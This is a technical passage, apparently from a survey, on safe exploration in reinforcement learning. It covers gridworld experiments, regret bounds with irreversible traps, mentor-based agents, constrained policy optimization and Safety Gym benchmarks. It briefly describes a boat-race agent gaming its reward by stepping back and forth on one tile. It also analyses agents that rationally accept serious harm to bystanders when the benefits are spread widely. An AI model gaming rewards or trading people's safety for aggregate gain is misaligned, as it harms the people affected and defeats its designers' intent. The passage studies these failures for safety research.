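Leike and colleagues built an environment called island navigation to test safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. It isn't waterproof, so it breaks if it enters the water, and the episode ends. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. From its first step, it also observes its distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical moves, which gives it the warning it needs. It is supposed to earn as much reward as it can while keeping that distance above zero at all times, including while it learns.

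The researchers trained Rainbow and A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, for a million steps each. They used 20 random starting points and removed the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variation. Both algorithms learned to solve the task, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither could treat the distance to the water as a limit, so they did not use it, and the experiment therefore did not test whether this warning could help. It is good evidence that ordinary algorithms do harm while they learn a task with a correct reward.

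Every environment in the collection has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. If the two differ, Leike and colleagues call the problem one of specification. Their gridworld version of the boat race is a specification problem because the agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth on one tile, while the hidden function counts progress around the track. If the reward and the performance function are identical, they call the problem one of robustness. They classify safe exploration as a robustness problem, along with unfamiliar environments, adversaries and self-modification.

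"AI Safety Gridworlds" suggests that agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent would probably earn more reward. A faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct the fault, so the paper suggests that safety research should give specification higher priority. The paper is right about what agents eventually learn. The agents on the island did learn to stay out of the water, but only after more than 100 robots had broken, each of which the simulator replaced for free. Self-correction is less reassuring if the first accident destroys the learner or kills somebody.

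The classification also has a gap. The robot is supposed to stay out of the water even while learning, but the performance function is the same as the reward, so a robot that broke 100 times before learning a perfect route can still get a full score. The researchers had to count steps into the water separately. Reward and performance match for the trained robot, but whether they match during training depends on whether past accidents count toward performance.

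An agent can also avoid the water and still fail at its task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trained DQN agents on the island with a negative reward for entering the water. An agent that did not receive the distance information learned to stay safe by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start, and it failed to reach the goal consistently. The original layout also makes it fairly easy to be safe. According to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), moving away from the goal there coincides with moving towards the water, so an agent that heads for the goal mostly moves away from danger as well. In the hospital, by contrast, the shortest route may run right past the stairs.

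### A gamble with known odds

An agent can do harm even when no random move interferes and it knows every relevant number. Suppose it has 100 steps left and a safe method that earns 1 point a step. An untried method earns 2 points a step with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it breaks the agent permanently on first use and causes a further loss of L points. The expected totals are:

safe method: 100 × 1 = 100

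untried method: 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × L = 180 − 0.1L.

Trying the new method is right if 180 − 0.1L is more than 100, so when L is below 800. If L is 500, the expected total is 130, and an agent that refuses gives up 30 points on average. But in one world in ten, the agent that tries breaks down and finishes at −500 instead of 100. Nothing it learns afterwards can make up for this, which is why theorists have studied what a learner can guarantee when some mistakes are irreversible.

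The limit of 800 depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. With n steps left, the gamble is worth taking if L is below 8n, so an agent with 1,000 steps left should accept a possible loss of nearly 8,000. The limit also rises with the number of agents that can use the result. Suppose one robot in a fleet of m identical robots tries the method while the others wait briefly to see whether it works. If it does, all of them earn 200. If it fails, one robot breaks and the others earn 100 each with the safe method. Ignoring the short wait, the trial is worthwhile if L is below 900m − 100, or 89,900 for a fleet of 100. An agent that calculates correctly can therefore risk very serious harm if the benefits are spread widely enough. The people who benefit may not be the ones who get hurt. In the laundry passage, the porter bears the whole injury, while the time saved goes to patients all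 over the hospital.

It is doubtful whether this counts as a failure. For Amodei and colleagues, safe exploration means avoiding consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. When L is below 800, the gamble passes that test if judged in advance, and fails it only in hindsight if the agent was unlucky.

Saunders and colleagues use a stricter standard, defining catastrophic actions as those that a human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. No finite value of L can express this, because a long enough future or a large enough fleet would outweigh it. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends such absolute prohibitions. He argues that an agent loses little by following them, since extremely harmful acts are very unlikely to be the best ones and there is little value in learning about them. But almost every action carries some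 tiny risk of killing somebody, so a strict prohibition would forbid driving to the supermarket. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation so that sufficiently small risks count as zero. The 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a porter would probably round to zero, and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one probably would not, depending on how finely one rounds.

If L accurately measures how bad the harm is, the agent in the gamble made the right decision and had bad luck. If the designers conclude from the damage that no gain in speed could have justified the risk, then L was too low and the reward was incorrect. The gamble therefore shows that harm can follow from a correct reward and a correct goal, but it is a weak example of something going wrong. The Q-learning agent at the cliff is a better example, because its falls teach it nothing it needs to know.

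The agent's estimate of the odds also has to be right. With L at 500, the gamble is worthwhile only if the untried method has at least about a 0.86 probability of working. An agent that believes the probability is 0.9 when it is 0.8 is mistaken, and its accident results from not knowing what an action will do. The designers can't tell from one accident whether the agent's estimate was wrong. They would have to look at many such decisions and check whether about one in ten ended badly.

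### What remains after deployment

Random moves imposed on an agent are the easiest source of harm to remove. López and Cruz switch them off when they evaluate their trained agents, and designers can do the same when they deploy one. Leike and colleagues only reduced Rainbow's exploration rate to 0.01 by the end of training, but even at that rate an agent on the edge of the cliff would fall on about 2.7 percent of its attempts.

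Removing the randomness can also make a learned strategy less effective. In another of their environments, an adversary guesses which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other. Rainbow learned to keep bumping into a wall until a random move sent it left or right, which worked reasonably well at first but poorly as the exploration rate fell. Designers therefore need to test an agent again after switching off its exploration.

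If the designers also stop all further training, the agent can no longer learn from new penalties or forget earlier ones. It may incur the same penalty every day, but those accidents are no longer part of learning by trial. The agent can still experiment deliberately, though. A robot that learned in training to try unfamiliar doors early in a delivery will keep doing so in a new hospital, where it may not know what is behind them. A fixed policy can also keep taking justified gambles if it learned to weigh an immediate risk against the value of information it could use later in the same episode.

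If the agent keeps learning while it works, all four sources of harm can remain. Training it in a simulator first does not rule them out, Barrington explains, because no simulation matches the real world in every respect, so the agent will meet actions whose results it has never seen. Its designers will usually want it to keep learning about these actions, so it must sometimes take actions that are not the best available, and some of those could be catastrophic. Forgetting is a further danger. The DQN agents that Lipton and colleagues describe returned to catastrophic states for as long as they went on learning. A self-driving car with this weakness would forget from time to time to avoid pedestrians, and would relearn it only by hitting one.

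## What can be guaranteed when some mistakes are irreversible

When mistakes can be permanent, no algorithm can guarantee that a learner with no prior knowledge and nobody to ask will do nearly as well as the best policy, even if its reward and goal are correct. Most positive results avoid this limit by giving the learner a mentor.

### Regret, traps and ergodicity

Suppose the hospital's robot works for T steps and nobody ever resets it. Its regret is its expected shortfall against the best policy over the run, from the same starting state. Theorists usually count learning as successful if regret is sublinear, meaning that regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. If regret is √T, for example, the robot loses 100 points over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 a step, and 1,000 points over a million steps, or 0.001 a step.

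In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow at least in proportion to T. If the robot falls into a stairwell that it cannot leave and loses 1 point a step from then on, its average loss approaches 1 point a step, whatever it does there.

Much of learning theory rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that a suitable policy will eventually lead from any state to any other. The exact condition varies. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* requires only that one policy visit every state infinitely often. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) requires that every fixed policy produce an ergodic Markov chain. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends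 only on the present one, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls it ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not get caught in a cycle. In a hospital with a lift, a robot that ends up in the basement can ride back up, which is enough for the weaker condition. Under the stronger condition, even a robot with a very bad fixed policy would eventually pass through every room.

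In an ergodic environment, the agent can recover from any mistake, so an algorithm can simply favour states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before enough exploration had taken place. The other common approach is to divide time into episodes and reset the agent after each one. Kosoy notes that theorists who do not assume a reset often take earlier mistakes as given when they measure regret in each episode, so falling into a trap adds little regret. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

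Whether an environment is ergodic also depends on what its states include. If a state includes only the robot's position, the hospital may count as ergodic, because the robot can return to the pharmacy after injuring a patient. If it also includes the patient's health, the hospital is not ergodic, because the robot cannot undo a permanent injury.

### Two buttons

A simple example shows why theorists need some assumption of this kind. A robot must press one of two buttons, and its choice is final. In world A, the left button gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the right button gives 0 for ever. In world B, the buttons are the other way round. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the worlds, so it presses the left button with the same probability q in both. The best policy earns T points in either world. Hence

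expected regret in world A = (1 − q)T

expected regret in world B = qT.

The two add up to T, so one of them must be at least T/2. Tossing a fair coin gives T/2 in both worlds, and no algorithm can do better than that in its worse world. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

The difficulty arises only because the choice is permanent. If the robot could choose again at every step, it would press left once, switch if it received nothing, and lose at most 1 point however long it worked. If a third button gave 0.6 points a step forever in both worlds, a cautious robot could press it and lose 0.4T in either one. That is slightly less than T/2, but it still grows in proportion to T.

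The reward is correct in both worlds, and the robot pursues exactly that reward. It fails because it can only find out which button is good by pressing one. Better learning cannot help, because the robot learns nothing until after it has chosen. The proof assumes that the robot starts with no information about which button is good, so it would no longer hold if a label marked the good one.

### Staying where return is possible

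Moldovan and Abbeel propose restricting the agent to exploration from which it can return. Their algorithm searches a subset of the policies guaranteed to be safe in this sense and picks one that explores well. It works with most earlier methods that give the agent a bonus for exploring. In experiments that included exploring Martian terrain, it explored better than the classical methods, presumably because a rover can't keep exploring once it is stuck in a crater.

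Moldovan and Abbeel describe the resulting exploration as safe but potentially suboptimal. Their rule would forbid pressing either of the two buttons, since neither choice allows a return. The agent also needs to know enough about its surroundings to judge whether it can get back. In the hospital, the rule would protect patients only if their health were part of the state.

### An agent that has to try everything

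Since sublinear regret is out of reach, we could settle for a weaker requirement, asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well, eventually, as the best policy could from the agent's current situation, even if that situation is a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker requirement is dangerous.

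They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired precision. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, written V, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, scaled so that the maximum reward for ever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V(best policy from here) − V(agent's policy from here) → 0 with probability 1.

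A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to make the average of these differences over time go to zero.

The theorem's main assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions leads to a value that approaches 1. An event is accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following some fixed plan for k steps would cause the event with a probability of at least some ε above zero. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses even the ability to destroy itself, which the paper calls being incapacitated.

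The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring and the agent tries a certain plan in it exactly three times. A second world could be identical to the true one until the plan is tried a fourth time, and then pay the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the fourth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world, it keeps passing up a value of 1, while its own value cannot approach 1 under No Heaven. It therefore fails the definition of asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent must try the plan infinitely often.

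An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying even a plan that can destroy it. If it didn't know whether it could fly by jumping from high enough, for example, it would have to jump, and keep jumping for as long as it survived. If each attempt carries a risk of destruction of at least ε, the probability that the agent survives n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. At a risk of 1 percent per attempt, it has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 attempts.

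Cohen and colleagues prove almost the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the opportunity has to recur in a positive fraction of all steps. Three known designs for asymptotically optimal agents have the same outcome even without the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem covers any event, so it applies to killing a patient as much as to the agent's own destruction. But it sets no deadline, so the agent might survive for a billion years. Incapacitation can also be harmless, since a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. Most importantly, the theorem concerns only agents that succeed in every computable environment. The paper's introduction goes too far in extending it to any agent that cannot rule out any of these environments in advance. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward given its beliefs, rules out no computable environment,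 but Cohen and colleagues themselves point out that it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

### Whether a Bayesian agent needs a guarantee

AIXI is a Bayesian agent. It starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each way the world might be, and updates it on evidence. Cohen and colleagues show with a small example how such an agent gives up exploring. One action always pays 1/2. Another pays nothing before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that the second action never pays and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 a step. At step 0, the second action has a 1 in 4 chance of paying already, so the value of trying it once is

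0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability for "never" becomes 102/103. The value of one more try is then at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

so it stops for good. If the action would have started paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of time.

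Given the agent's beliefs, stopping was correct. Cohen and colleagues find AIXI's behaviour reasonable in view of their theorem. A guarantee covering every possible world would force the agent to give up expected reward, or risk its existence, for the sake of worlds it considers very unlikely. A Bayesian agent therefore has no use for such a guarantee, but its designers may want one because they cannot be sure that its prior is any good.

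A bad prior matters much more where mistakes are permanent. Suppose the robot in front of the two buttons is 99 percent confident that the left one is good. It presses left and expects a regret of 0.01T. If the two worlds are equally common, its expected regret is actually 0.5T, fifty times as much. In an environment without traps, evidence would gradually correct the error. Here the robot discovers the error only once it is in the trap. Excessive pessimism also tends to persist, because a robot that wrongly believes every unfamiliar door is fatal never opens one to find out.

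Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, list two requirements for relying on Bayesian inference. The prior must include the true world, or something close to it, and the agent must be able to calculate or approximate the updated probabilities. The calculation is easy if the prior includes only a few possible worlds, but then the true world is unlikely to be among them.

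### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can learn about a danger without trying it by watching someone who knows more. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor act. It lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor.

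Mentee holds beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy. It measures the information in a stretch of experience by how far the experience moves those beliefs:

information gain = Σ (new probability) × log(new probability / old probability), summed over the hypotheses.

If Mentee thinks two hypotheses equally likely and one action by the mentor would settle the matter, the expected gain is log 2, or about 0.69. If it is already 99 percent sure of one of them, the expected gain is about 0.06. The probability that it defers to the mentor is

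β = Σ [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, (η/m) × V(m, k)), summed over m ≥ 1 and k = 0 to m − 1,

where V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The fractions in square brackets add up to 1, so β cannot exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove that β goes to zero with probability 1 and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If β kept returning to some positive level, Mentee would have to learn an infinite amount. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts what following the mentor would earn, and it would detect if its own policy earned less. The proof assumes that the hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee gives little weight to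 the very distant future.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, although this one knew every danger, which few human supervisors do.

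Mentee's guarantee is limited because it compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current position. Mentee would satisfy it even at the bottom of the stairwell, if the mentor could do no better from there. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalize badly and destroy itself while following its own best guess.

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

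Kosoy had already proved a guarantee that counts the loss from the beginning. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any single action to an advisor and then observe what the advisor did and what happened. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have a probability of more than some ε of taking the best long-term action, but it can otherwise perform poorly. If every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random is sufficient.

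The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action is safe under all of them, because the advisor never enters traps. In front of the two buttons, the agent would delegate once and the advisor would press the good one.

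Let γ be the discount factor and α = 1 − γ, so that the agent in effect plans about 1/α steps ahead. Kosoy's bounds are

regret: of order α^(−3/4)

number of delegations: of order α^(−1/4).

With γ at 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 steps. If we ignore all other factors, the agent would lose about 1,000 points and delegate about 10 times. But the regret bound also grows with N^1.5, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would exceed the total reward available unless the horizon were longer than a trillion steps. Kosoy's theorem shows that sublinear regret is possible with traps, but it is of little use for predicting a real robot's losses. The theorem also requires the environment to be one of the N hypotheses, so a wrong prior is as serious a problem here as for any Bayesian agent.

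### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted to avoid Bayesian inference. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. If the agent avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step, its average payoff is high, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, to go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

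Access to a mentor doesn't guarantee safety if the agent rarely asks for help. If the share of steps on which it asks shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret provably goes to 1, so in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and what the agent learns in one section doesn't help it identify the safe action in another. Suppose a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent takes about 450,000 such risks, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 1 in 80,000.

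To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues make two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other is local generalization, which means that advice remains nearly as good in similar situations:

|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and L limits how fast advice becomes unreliable. Their agent runs a standard learning algorithm but asks for help when the present situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action that the algorithm proposes. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps each mistake cheap. If n numbers describe each situation, the agent's regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps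 on which it asks also goes to zero.

This agent only avoids catastrophe, which a robot could also do by staying in the cupboard if that were safe. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends the result to earning reward. It measures regret by comparing the rewards of the agent and the mentor on separate runs from the same start. If the mentor chooses the good button and the agent the bad one, the agent's regret is about T. The main theorem shows that, under similar assumptions, both regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). It holds without resets and with infinitely many states, where the agent cannot ask about each state once. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier work that guaranteed sublinear regret under these conditions.

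The proof shows that, over T steps, MDP regret (the shortfall in total reward in a Markov decision process) is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. An action that sends the agent somewhere worse than the mentor would have gone can reduce its total reward by at most about T, so if the total probability of such errors goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

The exponent makes the guarantee weak when n is large. With n at 1 and all other factors ignored, average regret falls as T^(−1/4) and reaches 0.1 after 10,000 steps. With n at 10, it falls as T^(−1/22) and takes 10²² steps to reach 0.1, and a hospital robot's camera produces many more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that an initial set of data could greatly reduce the need for questions. They also compare the agent only with its mentor,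 so the guarantee means little if the mentor performs poorly, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best policy with the help of a safe but clumsy advisor.

The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar its situation is, and some evidence suggests that this is hard. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests on CoinRun in which the coin had moved and the agent could hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than they were built to detect. A simple rule of asking for help when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a set threshold worked better.

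### Learning with nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent either follows a policy learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the agent sees that reward only if it acts.

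Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that knows how far each situation is from those it trained on, and knows that its policy earns a positive reward in fully familiar ones. They assume that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the policy earns 0.5 in a fully familiar situation and L is 2, it earns at least 0 at a distance of 0.25 and at least −1.5 at a distance of 1. The agent can therefore explore close to what it knows, where mistakes do little harm, and abstain farther out. It divides the situations into small regions and stops acting in a region once it has enough evidence that the policy does badly there. It explores farther from familiar situations when it will run for longer. If the situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, its regret is sublinear in the length of the run.

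This does not contradict the two-button proof, because the agent now has a safe fallback and some prior knowledge about how quickly things can go wrong. Both are easier to supply in some settings than in others. A delivery robot that is unsure can usually stop in the corridor, but a car on a motorway cannot safely do nothing. In the model, a disaster is also just a large negative reward in a single step, after which the next situation arrives as usual, so there are no traps in Kosoy's sense. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from anything in the agent's training, the agent cannot explore safely and no algorithm achieves sublinear regret.

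## Constrained and safe reinforcement learning

Few engineers could check the assumptions behind the guarantees above. In practice, engineers usually decide how much harm to tolerate, measure harm separately from the reward, and train the agent to stay below that limit. Most of these methods make the finished agent safer, but fewer limit the harm it does while learning, and those that do rely on some prior knowledge of what is safe.

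### A separate limit on harm

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives both a reward r and a cost c after each action. It must find a policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over all runs the policy might produce, γ is the discount factor, and d is the limit the designers choose. They can add more costs, each with its own limit. The hospital's engineers might give a reward for each delivery and a cost of 1 for every second the robot spends within half a metre of a person.

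In 2019, OpenAI proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard framework for safe exploration. If designers instead put safety into the reward as a penalty, they have to choose its weight before training, without knowing how safe the resulting agent will be. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* how much the result can depend on that weight. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe area. The robot left the safe area very often when the penalty had a weight of 1, and at a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, designers set a separate limit on how much harm they accept, and the algorithm works out the weight.

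OpenAI also expected costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies no matter what the robot is building. Critics object that designers can get a cost wrong as easily as a reward. OpenAI answers that designers can learn costs from human feedback, as they already do with rewards.

Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose a fast route earns the robot 20 points at a cost of 40, a slow route earns 14 points at a cost of 10, and the limit is 25. The best permitted policy chooses between the routes at random with equal probability, which earns an average of 17 points at an average cost of 25. This policy meets the limit even though every run on the fast route exceeds it.

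### Raising the price of harm

The most common way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with an adjustable price λ on each unit of cost. The problem becomes

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If a policy exceeds the limit, a high enough λ makes its score as bad as one likes, so only policies within the limit can win. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy using r − λc as the reward, and then it updates the price:

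new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it.

Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.01, and the robot finds the best route for the current λ before each update. The fast route is better at first, and its cost of 40 is 15 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.15. The fast route is then worth 20 − 0.15 × 40 = 14 points and the slow one 12.5, so the robot stays on the fast route and λ rises to 0.30. Now the fast route is worth 8 points and the slow one 11. The robot switches to the slow route, its cost drops to 10, and λ falls back to 0.15, so the robot returns to the fast route. It keeps switching, with an average cost of 25 from the second round on.

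A neural network changes its policy more gradually, so the swings are usually milder. Achiam and colleagues still found that this kind of method often overcorrected or undercorrected during training, although it usually ended with a policy within the limit. Their four-legged robot roughly stayed within the limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its unsafe behavior increased faster than the penalty weight could. In simpler tasks, they tried starting the penalty weight at 1,000, which kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

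The method needs no prior knowledge of what is safe, which makes it easy to use. It also means that the agent has to do harm before the penalty for harm increases.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update, it uses data from the current policy to estimate how a slightly different policy would perform, and then solves

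maximize the estimated reward of the new policy

subject to its estimated cost ≤ d

and its average distance from the current policy ≤ δ.

The distance measures how much the action probabilities change. The restriction matters because the estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the one that produced the data. CPO calculates the weight on cost from scratch at every update, so the weight does not lag behind the agent's behaviour. If an estimation error pushes the agent over the limit and no permitted step leads back within it, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

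Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy satisfies

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old policy. The denominator makes this a weak guarantee when the agent plans far ahead. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing. With the same γ and δ, the permitted excess is below 5 only if ε is less than about 0.004.

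CPO did much better in experiments than this bound requires. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in simple tasks and enforced the limit approximately in all tasks. It also used a learned model to predict whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state, which allowed the algorithm to count some danger before it occurred. CPO remains influential, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses its update as a starting point.

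### A compliant policy with a harmful history

A researcher who tests only the finished policy can miss most of the harm. Suppose the cost of a delivery run falls evenly from 60 to the limit of 25 over 10,000 runs. The last policy complies, but the average cost along the way is 42.5, so

total cost = 10,000 × (60 + 25)/2 = 425,000

allowance = 10,000 × 25 = 250,000.

The robot has exceeded its allowance by 175,000, or 70 percent, but this can't be seen from its final behaviour. To make up the excess, it would have to complete another 7,000 runs without using any allowance, and even that would not help the patients it had already hurt.

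OpenAI therefore recommended measuring the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. If each run has 1,000 steps, the robot's cost rate is 0.0425, and the limit corresponds to 0.025. The measure also counts costs within the limit, since these are harmful too.

Training for long enough can dilute the cost rate, as OpenAI acknowledged. If the robot continues for another 90,000 runs at a cost of 25, its average falls to 26.75 per run and looks nearly compliant, although the total excess is still 175,000. A steady cost and one that swings wildly can also have the same rate. Reporting the total cost and the largest spikes alongside the rate would be better, particularly when the harm cannot be undone.

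### Safety Gym

OpenAI compared algorithms on these measures in Safety Gym, which has three simulated robots: a point that moves on a flat surface, a small car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target while avoiding things like danger zones, fragile vases, and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three kinds of task, and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at the start of every episode so that agents cannot memorize a route.

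In the main experiments, the limit was 25 steps with unsafe contact per episode of 1,000 steps. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so even an agent that always stayed within the limit could have made 250,000 unsafe steps.

OpenAI tested two ordinary algorithms that ignored the costs, PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), along with a Lagrangian version of each and CPO. The table gives each algorithm's average results over the 18 tasks, as multiples of PPO's.

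| Method | Reward of final policy | Cost of final policy above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

OpenAI ranked any agent that met the limit above any agent that did not, which put the Lagrangian methods ahead of CPO. This ranking contradicted the 2017 results, although Achiam was an author of both papers. OpenAI attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder. Of the two Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward and PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly lower cost rate. OpenAI also left out the model that predicted danger, tuned every method by hand, and repeated each experiment only three times, so the ranking is less secure than the size of the gaps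 suggests.

The Lagrangian methods also gave up two thirds or more of the reward for safety, and on Doggo they earned almost nothing. A robot that has not learned to walk will bump into fewer vases, so having few safety violations is only impressive if the agent can do its job.

Later benchmarks extended this work to other settings. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) covers autonomous driving and criticizes the earlier code for needing tens of millions of interactions. *GUARD* (2023) builds on both Safety Gym and SafeRL-Kit. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* introduces safe-control-gym, a suite that also includes methods from control engineering. OpenAI's concern with costs incurred during training has been less influential. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy.

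As OpenAI noted, agents trained with these methods have to keep having accidents to learn from them. To be safe from the start, an agent needs another source of information about danger.

### Growing a set of safe policies

One such source is a policy that the designers already know is safe. The agent starts with that policy, measures how safe it is, and then also tries similar policies that cannot be much less safe.

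Suppose the hospital's engineers know that driving at 0.5 metres per second has a cost of at most 10 per run, and that the cost rises by at most 50 for each additional metre per second. With a limit of 25, the robot can safely drive at up to 0.8 metres per second, because 10 + 50 × 0.3 = 25. It tries that speed and establishes that the cost is at most 13. It can now go up to 1.04, because 13 + 50 × 0.24 = 25. By repeating this, it learns to drive faster while keeping the cost within the limit, as long as the engineers' assumptions hold.

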